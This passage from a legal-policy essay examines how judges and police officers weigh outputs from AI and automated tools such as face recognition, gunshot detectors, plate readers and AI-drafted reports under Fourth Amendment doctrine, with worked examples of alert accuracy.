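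The largest experiment took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that could search Pakistani statutes and case law, and randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. One group got the chatbot and training in how to use it, another got the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course. Judges trained to use the chatbot sent about 212 more prompts each than judges without it, while judges who got the chatbot and the general course sent about 25 more. In a district with a typical share of trained judges, courts resolved about 6% more cases a year than they would have with none, and the rate of appeals barely changed.

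In the chat logs, nearly 60% of the judges' prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already settled the legal conclusion and wanted help with the text. The remaining fifth asked the chatbot to do part of the judging, such as assessing the right decision or writing the reasoning without much input from the judge.

Judges who asked the AI for a decision did not necessarily accept it, and Mehmood and colleagues did not plant errors to see whether judges would catch them. The steady appeal rate is only weak reassurance, because an appeal shows only that a litigant was unhappy with the outcome. Higher courts may take years to decide which of these judgments were wrong.

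*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) measured how people handled a model's errors, using law students rather than judges. A default judgment is one that a court grants because the defendant never responded. The researchers worked with staff from the Superior Court of Los Angeles to build an assistant that checks whether a debt collector's paperwork meets seven legal requirements and quotes the passages it used for each answer. They asked 66 law students to review real cases, some with the assistant and some without. Students with the assistant were about 5 percentage points more accurate and took 26% less time per requirement. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some wrong answers on points that students without it got right.

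This result is much better than that of Shaw and Nave's participants, who used a faulty chatbot. The quotations may explain the difference, since a student could open the original page and check whether a payment date was there. But these students had also received 80 minutes of training and had up to ten minutes for each case. Worledge and colleagues did not test the assistant without quotations, so they can't say how much of the benefit came from the quotations.

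### What officers do with matches and alerts

There is much less evidence about police officers than about judges. How much an officer can check depends on the tool. An officer who receives a number-plate alert can read the plate and catch a misreading in seconds, but looking at the car won't reveal that the owner recovered it last week and the list of stolen cars is out of date. A face match is harder to check. The software picks out people who resemble the suspect, so an officer comparing the two photographs will probably see a resemblance even when the match is wrong. A useful check needs other evidence, such as where the person was at the time of the crime.

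Wrongful arrests after a face match, such as that of Angela Lipps, show that officers sometimes fail to check a match properly, but not how often. Ten known wrongful arrests would mean that half of all false matches led to one if officers had received 20, but only one in 2,000 if they had received 20,000. Counting wrongful arrests can't distinguish these cases because it leaves out the false matches that officers discarded. The number of known cases may also be too low, because some people who were wrongly arrested may have pleaded guilty or never learned that software was involved.

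The closest evidence from law enforcement concerns US immigration officers, who used a tool that recommended whether to detain or release people. In June 2017, the tool stopped recommending release. If officers had been judging each case for themselves, they should then have overridden the tool far more often, because it now recommended detaining people it would previously have recommended releasing. But *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that the probability of an override increased only slightly. Supervisors then cancelled out some of that increase by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release. The supervisors did not correct the officers' deference, much as a second crew member did not reduce errors in Skitka's flight simulator.

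These officers may not have trusted the machine. They may have taken the change as an instruction from their agency to detain more people, and obeyed it. Some police officers have also ignored software's predictions about where to patrol. They may be more tempted to follow a face match, because it gives them a suspect in an unsolved case.

### Judges reviewing police technology

Judges appear much less sceptical of machines when they review police conduct. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. *The Automated Fourth Amendment* (Sinha, 2024) analysed numerous state and federal court opinions on the technologies that police use to predict crime, detect it or identify who committed it. These include facial recognition, predictive analytics and ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that reports gunshots.

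Sinha concludes that the law has failed to require any real scrutiny of whether the automated technologies police use are reliable. Courts routinely defer to officers' judgement on reasonable suspicion and probable cause, and that deference now extends to the part of the judgement that officers leave to a machine. This conclusion is about what courts require of the police, so it doesn't show how often judges would accept an alert if they knew the system's error rate.

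Court opinions also come from an unrepresentative set of cases. If an alert leads officers to stop a man and they find a gun, prosecutors may charge him, and his lawyer may ask a judge to exclude the gun from evidence. If they find nothing, they usually let him go, and no judge hears about the false alert. These judges therefore see far more of a system's successes than its failures, so a system that is usually wrong could look dependable to them.

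### Why judges might question scores but accept alerts

No experiment has established why judges who readily override a risk score so seldom question police technology. Judges may be trusting people in both situations, especially police and prosecutors. *Man and machine* cites a 1975 study of bail in which judges claimed to weigh many factors but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A risk score competes with such advice, whereas a gunshot alert usually reaches the judge as part of an officer's own account, so the judge may be deferring to the officer and hardly thinking about the machine. This would explain both behaviors, but a single bail study from 50 years ago is weak evidence for it.

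Judges also have less freedom when reviewing a police officer's decision than when using machine advice themselves. A judge reviewing a stop asks whether the officer had sufficient grounds, and an officer can have sufficient grounds and still be wrong. But this can't be the whole explanation, because federal appeals courts decide afresh whether the facts amounted to reasonable suspicion, and so can ask how reliable an alert was.

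Judges may also be influenced by the consequences they can see. A bail judge often has the defendant in the room, and sympathy can affect judges even when the law says it shouldn't. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A sympathetic portrayal of the defendant had influenced the judges, but it did not influence the model. In a dispute over a search, the most visible consequence often weighs against the defendant, because excluding the evidence may free someone who really did have a gun. Experiments have also found that judges are prone to hindsight bias, which could make an alert seem more reliable once the judge knows what the police found.

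Utah would be a good place to test how much seeing the defendant matters. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a second randomised trial of the PSA there, in which judges made the first bail decision from paper files without a live hearing. If seeing the defendant leads judges to override a score, judges in Utah should override it less often than judges who hold live hearings. The Utah judges also ruled on probable cause at the same sitting, using the police officer's sworn statement. The same judge could therefore reject a risk score and accept an officer's account of a machine's alert within a few minutes.

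Finally, judges may not question police technology because nobody asks them to. A defence lawyer may not know that the police used a tool, or may lack the data to challenge it. Without a challenge, courts can miss defects even in paperwork that involves no AI. In Los Angeles, defendants respond to only 6% of debt-collection cases, and the court's attorneys spend about four minutes checking each request for a default judgment. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 requests that the court had granted and found that six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

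## When can a machine's output justify a stop, a search or an arrest?

American courts apply the Fourth Amendment to police action that starts with a machine, and have no separate rules for it. Under the amendment, police ordinarily need a warrant supported by probable cause, according to the Congressional Research Service. But officers can stop someone briefly on weaker grounds, and they can arrest a suspect in public without a warrant. Alerts often lead to these kinds of stops and arrests, in which no judge sees the evidence until afterwards.

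### Reasonable suspicion and probable cause

A brief stop requires reasonable suspicion, a standard that comes from *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). In that case, a Cleveland detective saw two men repeatedly walk past a shop window and peer in, and suspected that they were planning a robbery. The Supreme Court held that an officer must be able to point to specific facts that would justify the stop to a reasonable observer, and that a hunch is not enough. To frisk someone for weapons, the officer also needs reason to think that the person is armed and dangerous. Gee (2024) argues in *Don't Shoot!* that courts have weakened this test since 1968 and tend to give police the benefit of the doubt.

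An arrest or a full search requires probable cause, which the Supreme Court described in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) as a "fair probability". The Court has never attached a percentage to this standard. Lawyers usually assume that probable cause requires the same amount of evidence whatever the police want to do. *The Fourth Amendment's Hidden Intrusion Doctrine* (Abelson, 2025) argues instead that the Court implicitly considers how far the police intrude on a person's privacy or liberty. If so, a face match that would support searching someone's car might not support jailing that person.

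The grounds must also concern the particular person. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police with a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender for heroin also searched a customer. The Supreme Court held that being near people under suspicion did not give the police probable cause to search him. Many tools identify only a place, a vehicle or a kind of behaviour, so an officer who acts on their output still has to connect it to a person. Courts consider what the officer knew at the time, so finding a gun can't justify the stop that led to it.

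### Whose inference deserves "due weight"?

In *Ornelas v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court settled how appeals courts should review these decisions. Detectives in Milwaukee noticed a car with California plates outside a motel. The names of the car's owner and a motel guest appeared in a federal database of known and suspected drug traffickers. The two men agreed to a search of the car. A deputy who had searched about 2,000 cars for drugs noticed a loose panel by the back seat with a rusty screw next to it. He removed the panel and found cocaine.

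This case requires appeals courts to decide afresh whether the facts amount to reasonable suspicion or probable cause. But the Court also told them to give "due weight" to the inferences that local judges and police officers draw from those facts. The Court accepted that an experienced deputy could see a loose panel in an old car as a hiding place, though most people would see wear and tear. The database match was only one of the facts from which people drew inferences.

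Some tools now draw the inference themselves. Brennan-Marquez (2017), in *Plausible Cause*, imagines software that names a New York apartment as suspicious, and police who apply for a search warrant by telling the judge only how often the software is right. Brennan-Marquez argues that probable cause obliges the police to explain why the facts they observed suggest a crime, so that a judge can examine the explanation, and that it has never been a matter of statistics. On that view, a success rate alone can't support a warrant, however high it is. One could argue instead that the judge should sign, because if 2,000 searches entitle a deputy to some deference, a model that has learned from millions of cases might seem entitled to more.

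Selbst (2017), in *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords*, replies that machines are not magical, that an explanation is useful only in relation to a particular question, and that people and machines have different strengths. An officer's "training and experience" can be as hard to examine as a model, but a lawyer can at least ask the officer how many cars with loose panels contained nothing.

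An older rule about police bulletins could guide courts on software outputs. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed an officer to stop a man because another department had issued a "wanted" flyer about him. The officer did not need to know the evidence behind the flyer, but the issuing department needed reasonable suspicion. Under the same rule, an officer could act on an output without understanding the program, provided that somebody could later show the court what facts the output rested on. The court would give due weight to the person who can explain the inference. A tool's test results could still count heavily, as evidence of reliability that the court examines for itself. In practice, Sinha found that courts have often extended their deference to the part of the judgement that officers left to a machine.

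### Face matches

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to extend it in *Osorio v. Kilmer*. In August 2024, a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, with what seemed to be a fake Texas driving licence. The teller refused and the man left. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026) reports that Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's security camera through facial recognition software. The software returned an old booking photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a different man.

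At most one of them could have been the man at the bank, so the results alone showed that the software could be wrong. Kilmer settled on Osorio, for reasons not explained in the lawsuit. According to the suit, Osorio and the man in the image had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair, and Kilmer did nothing more to confirm the match. Under his department's policy, a match was only a lead and could not by itself establish a suspect's identity. Kilmer obtained an arrest warrant by telling the court that he had used "investigatory tools".

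Police arrested Osorio in Florida and took him to Kentucky, where he was indicted for forgery. Uniting Now dates the arrest to 9 January 2025 and his release on bond to 24 January, but ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) dates the arrest to 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2025, after Osorio showed he had been at work in Nebraska at the time of the crime. He then sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

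Judge S. Chad Meredith let the suit go ahead and, at this stage, denied Kilmer immunity. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone committed a crime. He compared relying on an unverified match to shaking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions. But he was ruling on a motion to dismiss, which requires a judge to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and evidence may show that he did more checking than the suit alleges. Other courts do not have to follow a trial judge's ruling.

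A judge in Detroit had earlier dismissed a similar suit by Porcha Woodruff, whom police arrested when she was eight months pregnant and held for 10 hours. SAN's *Judge dismisses claim after facial recognition led to wrongful arrest* reports that the facial recognition match was only part of the basis for the arrest, as the victim of the crime had also picked Woodruff's photograph from a set.

That gave the Detroit police evidence that Kilmer allegedly lacked, but it was weaker than it looks. The software picks out lookalikes, so a witness who then chooses the same face may only be confirming the resemblance. Phone records or, in Osorio's case, a call to his employer would be better corroboration. The ACLU's tally, *more than a dozen wrongful arrests*, lists fourteen people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after relying on a false match.

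### Gunshot alerts

ShotSpotter, the best-known gunshot detection system, uses 20 to 25 sensors per square mile, on rooftops and traffic lights. It locates a bang by comparing what several sensors pick up. As Gee's earlier article *Bang!* explains, the company's staff listen to the recording and decide whether it was gunfire, and police often receive an alert within 30 to 45 seconds. The alert gives a time and a place but no description of who fired.

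In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), ShotSpotter had reported shots on a street in Peoria, Illinois, before dawn. An officer arrived about five minutes later, saw a car leaving and stopped it. A passenger, Terrill Rickmon, had been shot, and police found a gun under his seat. A federal appeals court upheld the stop by two votes to one. The majority doubted that a single alert would have been enough to justify the stop, but people had also called 911 about the shooting, the officer had arrived quickly, and the car was the only one on the street. The dissenting judge thought that none of this amounted to suspicion of that particular car, because innocent people also drive away from gunfire.

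The Wisconsin Supreme Court reached a similar result in *State v. Nimmer* (2022). Milwaukee officers arrived at the scene of an alert within about a minute and saw only one person, Avan Nimmer. He walked faster when he noticed them, turned one side of his body away and reached towards that side. The court held that these facts, together with the alert, gave the officers reasonable suspicion, so prosecutors could use the gun the officers found on him.

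Police would still need such facts even if the microphones were more accurate. In *United States v. Curry* (2020), officers in Richmond, Virginia, heard the shots themselves and arrived about half a minute later. They found several men walking in a field, shone torches on them and told them to lift their shirts. The full federal appeals court held that stopping one of the men was unlawful because the officers, though right about the gunfire, had no reason to suspect him in particular.

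Officers can add very little to an alert. *Bang!* describes how San Francisco police approached a 26-year-old man on New Year's Eve 2021, minutes after an alert for two gunshots. He was alone and kept his left hand in his jacket pocket. The officers frisked him and found a pistol, and he faced a felony charge. His lawyer later learned that the sensors had recorded fireworks. That error alone would not make the stop unlawful, because the officers did not know of it. But the other grounds for the stop were weak, since a hand in a pocket on a winter night is much weaker evidence than Nimmer's reaction to the police. Even so, both men were alone near the source of an alert, and a lenient judge could treat the two cases alike.

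Gee would go further and prohibit use of the technology without individual suspicion. *Bang!* relies on *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), in which the Supreme Court struck down roadblocks police had set up to look for drugs. The comparison is strained because a microphone, unlike a roadblock, doesn't stop anyone. It fits better where officers respond to alerts by stopping whoever is nearby.

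### Plate readers

An automated plate reader photographs passing cars, converts each plate into text and compares it with lists of wanted vehicles. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a reader on a patrol car misread a 3 as a 7 and flagged Denise Green's car as stolen. The stolen plate belonged to a grey truck, but Green was driving a burgundy Lexus. The officers with the camera did not confirm the reading, and a sergeant stopped Green without first reading her full plate. Officers pointed guns at her and handcuffed her.

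The trial judge ruled for the police without a trial, but the Ninth Circuit reversed. It held that an unconfirmed hit alone does not create reasonable suspicion and that a jury should decide whether the sergeant had acted reasonably. The police department knew that its readers made mistakes and trained officers to check hits before stopping anyone. As in *Osorio*, the department's own instructions made it harder to defend an officer accused of ignoring them.

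Such errors still happen. The Washington Examiner's *An AI camera error put a baby at gunpoint* (2026), an opinion article by a lawyer for a group that sues over surveillance, describes body-camera footage of officers in Arkansas holding a couple with a small baby at gunpoint after a plate reader wrongly flagged their car as stolen.

A correct reading of a licence plate can justify a stop even when police don't know who is driving. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), a deputy looked up a pickup truck's plate and learned that the state had revoked the owner's licence. He stopped the truck without seeing the driver's face. The Supreme Court upheld the stop because he could reasonably assume that the owner was driving. It added that other facts could defeat that assumption, such as seeing a woman in her twenties at the wheel when the owner was a man in his sixties.

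Police may also be unable to rely on even an accurate result if they obtained it unlawfully. A judge in Oklahoma suppressed evidence in 2026 after finding that a deputy's warrantless search of plate-reader data violated the Fourth Amendment. The deputy had started following a rental car only because it had California plates, according to Police1's *Judge rules Okla. deputy's warrantless ALPR search violated Fourth Amendment* (2026). Such challenges may become more common because the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that collecting a phone's location history is a search, and the Washington Examiner article urges courts to apply the same reasoning to plate readers.

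### "Suspicious" driving patterns

The US Border Patrol also looks for patterns in plate-reader data. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a program that scans records of where cars have been, labels some of them "suspicious" and flags them for officers to pull over. Associated Press journalists revealed the program in 2025. In September 2025, an officer stopped a woman on a road trip through several states and said her driving pattern had been flagged. The Department of Homeland Security also has teams that flag people for their financial activity. The blog Techdirt quotes a finding by the news site 404 Media that local police use this intelligence to stop people "who are not suspected of any specific crime".

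A pattern flag means only that someone's lawful behaviour resembles that of criminals, whereas a stolen-car alert involves an alleged crime. Police relied on such resemblances long before AI, using written profiles of drug couriers, and the Supreme Court's rulings on those profiles are a useful guide. In *Reid v. Georgia* (1980), the Court rejected a stop that rested mostly on a profile, because the traits fitted a very large number of innocent travellers. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), it upheld the stop of a man who had paid $2,100 in cash for plane tickets, flown from Honolulu to Miami for just two days, and used a name that didn't match his telephone number. The agents' use of a profile did not count against them, because they could list the facts and the Court could judge those facts itself.

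An officer who knows only that software has flagged a route as suspicious has no such list. In *United States v. Arvizu* (2002), perhaps the closest precedent for a lawful stop, a sensor detected a vehicle on a back road in Arizona that smugglers used to avoid a checkpoint, and a Border Patrol agent went to look. He saw a minivan slow down sharply, a driver who avoided looking at him, and children whose knees were raised as if their feet rested on something. The Supreme Court upheld the stop based on all the facts taken together. The sensor led the agent to the minivan, but most of the grounds for suspicion came from his own observations.

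Courts may seldom have to decide whether a pattern flag is enough to justify a stop. Gee notes that under *Whren v. United States* (1996), an officer who sees a traffic offence may stop the driver whatever the officer's real motive. Police can therefore follow a flagged car until the driver changes lanes without signalling, then stop it for that. The judge reviews the lane change and may never learn of the flag. Laperruque reports that police concealed the real reason for several such stops, and that it emerged only through drivers' inquiries and court proceedings. The flag matters legally if officers detain the driver longer than the traffic offence requires, because the Supreme Court held in *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015) that prolonging a traffic stop to investigate another crime requires reasonable suspicion of that crime.

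### Police reports drafted by AI

When a language model drafts an officer's account, a judge may be unable to separate the machine's output from what the officer saw. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that a police report is often the only official record of an incident, and that it influences decisions on probable cause, detention and plea bargains. Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, writes reports from the audio from an officer's camera. Axon's chief executive thinks it could free up a quarter of an officer's time, according to a July 2026 post on Techdirt. The same post mentions an error by a report-writing program in Utah, whose draft said that an officer had turned into a frog.

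Any officer would notice that mistake but might not notice if a draft said a driver "stumbled" when he had only stepped off a kerb. That word could help to establish probable cause for drunk driving.

In November 2026, a court in Maricopa County, Arizona, released a man charged with drunk driving because an officer had used AI to help prepare the paperwork. When someone is arrested without a warrant, a judge or similar official must promptly decide whether the police had probable cause, usually from a written statement. According to *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026), the statement in this case described a car travelling at over 100 miles an hour, failing to stay in its lane and driving on the shoulder, and a driver whose breath smelled of alcohol. It ended with a notice that the officer had used a program called Truleo AI and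 that all the facts came from the officer's own account.

Daniel Fenzel, the commissioner who reviewed the statement, wrote that he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the factual allegations, in whole or in part. *Maricopa County court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* (Hatchett, 2026) reports that he could not determine probable cause. The facts would almost certainly have been enough if the officer had written them unaided. But Fenzel could not tell whether they came from the officer or from AI, and the notice did not resolve this because it was part of the same document.

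The order is a single early ruling and did not end the prosecution. The man still had a trial date on 12 November, which he missed. Another court could reasonably have accepted the officer's signature as a promise that the contents were true, as courts do when a colleague or a clerk helps with the typing. But a language model, unlike a typist, can add details that nobody dictated. Officers could easily meet Fenzel's objection by recording the key observations in their own words before opening the software, or by testifying to them.

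The ruling also gives police a perverse incentive to hide their use of AI. The officer lost because the statement disclosed it, and an identical statement without that disclosure would probably have succeeded.

### What the officer has to add

In most of these cases, courts treated the alert as one fact among others, and the outcome depended on what the officer added. How much the officer has to add depends on what the alert doesn't establish. A plate hit identifies a car, so reading the plate and confirming the record may be enough for a stop. A gunshot alert identifies a place, so the officer needs evidence that connects a person to it. A face match provides a name based on a resemblance, so the officer needs evidence that doesn't depend on appearance. A pattern flag doesn't identify a crime, so the officer must find nearly all the grounds for suspicion.

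Police have a serious argument for acting before they have all this, because a gunman can escape or a wounded person can die while they check. According to *Bang!*, New York's police believed that about 75% of the shots ShotSpotter picked up never led to an emergency call. In Oakland, residents reported fewer than an eighth of the 8,769 incidents that the system recorded in 2012 and 2013. These figures probably exaggerate the benefit, since people are unlikely to report gunfire when a sensor has misclassified a firework. In Newark, 75% of 3,632 alerts between 2010 and 2013 were false alarms. San Diego's police, however, classed only 72 of 584 alerts as unfounded.

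Setting a tool to give more alerts lets officers step in earlier but leads to more mistaken identifications, as Techdirt's *How AI Can Lead To False Arrests & Wrongful Convictions* (2026) explains. Doctors accept a similar trade-off when screening for infectious diseases, but a professional examines each flagged patient before acting.

Much of the case for speed is about getting to the scene, which the Fourth Amendment hardly restricts. Officers need suspicion to stop someone from leaving, but not to drive to an address, look for casualties or ask a passer-by what happened. A court can therefore require more than an alert for a stop without delaying medical help. Quick arrivals are also risky, because officers who expect a gunman may draw their weapons on the first person they see. Urgency is a much weaker argument for face matches. Kilmer was investigating a failed attempt to cash a cheque,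 and more than four months passed before the arrest, if the date in Uniting Now is correct.

Laperruque fears that police will let AI create the justification for their actions, in place of evidence and human review, which he calls "synthetic suspicion". His most telling example is ELITE, a tool that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to find people to deport. It maps where they may live and scores its confidence in each address. An ICE officer testified that a raid was based on an ELITE lead and that he did not know what data lay behind the system's recommendations. Under the rule for police bulletins, this would not matter if someone else at the agency could produce sound evidence for the lead. If nobody could, the lead would have been no better a basis for the raid than a bulletin issued without evidence.

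He also quotes a member of Congress, Bennie Thompson, who said ICE officials told him that a match in their facial recognition app was "definitive" and that officers could ignore a birth certificate showing American citizenship. If Thompson's account is accurate, the policy conflicts with the Supreme Court's approach in *Glover*, under which facts that contradict a computer record can remove the suspicion it created.

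*Green* and *Osorio* suggest that courts will reject synthetic suspicion when someone challenges it directly. Both cases reached a judge because an innocent person sued. A driver whom police release after ten minutes has little reason to sue.

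## How much should a machine's output count as evidence of suspicion?

A court that treats an alert as one fact among several must still decide how much weight to give it. The most useful figure is the share of the tool's alerts that are correct, which statisticians call its positive predictive value. When a tool looks for something rare, this share can be low even if the tool seldom makes mistakes.

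### When most alerts are wrong

In an invented example, a plate reader scans 100,000 cars, 20 of them stolen. It flags 95% of the stolen cars, or 19. It also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the other cars, or about 100, usually by misreading a character. The police therefore get about 119 alerts, and only 16% of them are right. Yet the reader's maker could truthfully advertise 99.9% accuracy, because the reader classified that share of all the scanned cars correctly.

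How often an alert is right depends on how common stolen cars are in a place, as well as on the machine. If 200 of the 100,000 cars were stolen, the same reader would produce 190 correct alerts and still only about 100 false ones, so 66% of its alerts would be right. A court therefore can't assume that a tool's alerts will be right as often in one city as they were in another.

Suppose that officers read each flagged plate themselves before stopping the car, and that this removes 95% of the misreads. Five false alerts remain alongside the 19 correct ones, so 79% of the remaining alerts are right. But officers who trust the screen may glance at the plate and see the number they expect, and they could still testify that they had checked it. If they remove only 20% of the misreads, 80 false alerts remain, and only 19% of the remaining alerts are right.

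Corroboration counts only if it is independent of the machine. A colleague who reads the number off the same screen adds no evidence. Neither does running the same software on the same photograph again, since it would probably repeat any mistake.

The law doesn't settle whether 16% is enough for a stop. But police can raise the figure to 79% with a check that takes seconds, which is a good reason for a court to find a stop without the check unreasonable.

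The accuracy figures that companies advertise may not be the ones a court needs. The ACLU's *Commonwealth v. Foster Amicus Brief* (2024), filed in a case about a stop that followed a ShotSpotter alert, argues that the system's accuracy claims account for how often it misses a gunshot but not how often it sends an alert when nobody fired. Similarly, the plate reader's 95% figure measures only the share of stolen cars it catches, so it would be the same whether the reader flagged 100 innocent drivers or 10,000.

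A tool with a low enough rate of false alerts can be reliable even when it looks for something rare. London's Metropolitan Police use live cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the system's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, and puts its rate of false alerts at 0.0003%, or three in a million. If the invented plate reader made false alerts that rarely, about 98% of its alerts would be right.

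### Searching a database of faces

Detectives more often use facial recognition after a crime, to compare an image of an unknown person with a large database of photographs. Every additional photograph is another chance of a false match. Suppose, again as an invention, that the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. The chance of at least one false match in a database of N photographs is then:

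1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

With 180,000 photographs, the chance is about 16%. With 19 million, the search would produce 19 false matches on average and would almost never produce none. (This assumes that the comparisons are independent and that the police don't demand a closer resemblance when the database is larger.)

Police can set a minimum score that a photograph must reach before facial recognition software returns it. Without a minimum, a search always returns somebody, and if the culprit's photograph isn't in the database, everybody it returns is innocent of the crime.

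The best official figures for Britain come from the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the software that police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory recruited 401 volunteers from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. It searched for their faces among about 180,000 images, sometimes with the volunteer's photograph in the database and sometimes without. The table shows the results at five minimum scores. The last three columns cover searches for people who were not in the database.

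| Minimum score | Right person returned, if in database | Wrong person returned: all searches | Wrong person returned: Black women | Wrong person returned: White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |

Lowering the minimum score from 0.80 to 0.70 finds hardly any more of the right people but returns a wrong person 12 times as often. If the culprit were in the database in one search out of ten, about 80% of the searches that return anyone at 0.80 would include the right person, compared with about 25% at 0.70.

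An average error rate can also mislead a court about the person in front of it. At 0.80, searches for Black women who weren't in the database returned a wrong person 9.9% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the average search. These errors put people whose photographs are in the database at risk, and the laboratory notes that most of the candidates belonged to the same demographic group as the person in the search image. A judge deciding whether police had grounds to arrest a Black woman should therefore use the 9.9% rate.

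The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) does not give the minimum score that police use, but it puts the chance of finding a person who is in the database at over 99%. In the table, only minimum scores of 0.80 or below reach that level. Police seem to have chosen this setting deliberately. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces successfully lobbied for a system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The Home Office said in December 2025 that it had bought a new algorithm, which police could use at settings with no significant difference between demographic groups.

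Police searches are harder than the test. The volunteers' photographs were in focus and showed the whole face, while detectives often have images from security cameras, dashcams and doorbells. They also search about 19 million photographs, roughly 100 times as many as in the test, and make around 25,000 searches a month. The National Physical Laboratory warns that police may need to adjust the minimum score for images of different quality.

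Tests in the United States show that a good algorithm can stay accurate when searching a very large database. In a search of 12 million mugshots run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the best algorithm missed 0.12% of the people who were in the database and wrongly returned someone in 0.3% of searches for people who were not, according to *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a page by Neurotechnology, one of the companies that took part. But the photographs being matched were also mugshots, and NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes its low error rates to mostly excellent photographs, which an attendant took of cooperative people. Algorithms have improved since then, but blurred or badly lit faces remain a problem.

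Official guidance gives a match little weight on its own. The US Department of Justice recommends that police use the results only as a lead, and never as the sole basis for identifying someone or for probable cause. The Home Office tells British police to seek corroboration before acting on a match. The judge in *Osorio v. Kilmer* refused to let an uncorroborated match justify an arrest. A court that allowed it would be trusting the software more than these governments do.

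### Informants, dogs, profiles and instruments

Judges are used to evidence from sources whose inner workings they can't inspect. In *Illinois v. Gates*, the Supreme Court set out how to weigh an informant's tip. Police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter accusing a married couple of dealing drugs. It predicted that the wife would drive to Florida and that the husband would fly there and drive the car back. Police found that the husband did fly to Florida, join his wife, and set off north with her by car the next morning. A judge issued a search warrant, and police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the car. The Court upheld the warrant, holding that judges should consider all the circumstances, including how reliable the informant is, how the informant knows, and how much the police have confirmed.

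Like an informant, a tool has a track record, which can be much longer than any person's. But corroboration works differently. The letter's author had predicted unusual travel plans, so when the prediction proved true, the police had reason to think the author also knew about the drugs. A face match comes with a name and perhaps an address from a database. Confirming that the person lives there shows that the database is up to date, but it is not evidence of who committed the crime.

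*Florida v. J.L.* (2000) is a closer precedent. An anonymous caller told Miami police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found a young man matching that description and frisked him. He had a gun, but the Supreme Court held the search unlawful because a tip has to be reliable about the crime, not just about how to find the person. An officer who finds a flagged car where the software located it has likewise confirmed the car's location but not the suspected crime.

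The comparison with a trained dog is the most favourable to the police. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a dog named Aldo signalled drugs at the door of a truck. The officer found ingredients for making methamphetamine, none of which Aldo was trained to detect. Weeks later Aldo signalled at the same truck again, and the officer found nothing of interest. Florida's highest court had required records of how often the dog was wrong in the field, but the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. If a genuine organisation has certified a dog after testing it in a controlled setting, a judge may presume that its signal provides probable cause. The defence can still challenge the training, the test or the handler's conduct.

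Many police tools could pass a controlled test, but such a test can't establish their positive predictive value in the field. If a dog detected 95% of drugs and gave a false signal at 5% of clean cars, 95% of its signals would be right in a test where half the cars contained drugs. On a road where one car in 100 contained drugs, only 16% would be right. This weakness in *Harris* matters less for dogs than for plate readers. A handler often brings a dog to a car that already seems suspicious, which raises the odds that it contains drugs, while plate readers scan every passing car.

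The Supreme Court distrusted drug dogs' field records partly because a dog that seems wrong may have smelled drugs that somebody had since removed. The Court's reason for doing without field records doesn't extend to plate readers, because police can tell when a plate was misread and count the false alerts exactly. A test in good conditions is also a weaker guide to the reliability of a face search, where the detective may have only a poor image, than to that of a dog, which does much the same job in training and on the road.

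A police profile is the best comparison for software that finds suspicious patterns in lawful behaviour, because both apply a lesson from past cases to a new person. *Plausible Cause* cites a 2016 article by Michael Rich, a law professor, who argues that a purely algorithmic inference does not satisfy a legal test that depends on all the circumstances. A model uses only the data it receives, whereas an officer may see something at the scene that changes the assessment. On this approach, courts should review a model's inference afresh, as they do with a profile, and decide for themselves whether the underlying facts are suspicious.

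That works when the facts are few, as in *Sokolow*, where the Court could list the cash, the short trip and the false name. It doesn't work for a model that combines hundreds of variables. Fresh review would also discard the one advantage a model may have over a profile, a measured success rate. The old profiles were often little more than folklore. Dissenting in *Sokolow*, Justice Thurgood Marshall pointed to cases in which agents had found it suspicious that a traveller left the plane first, last or in the middle.

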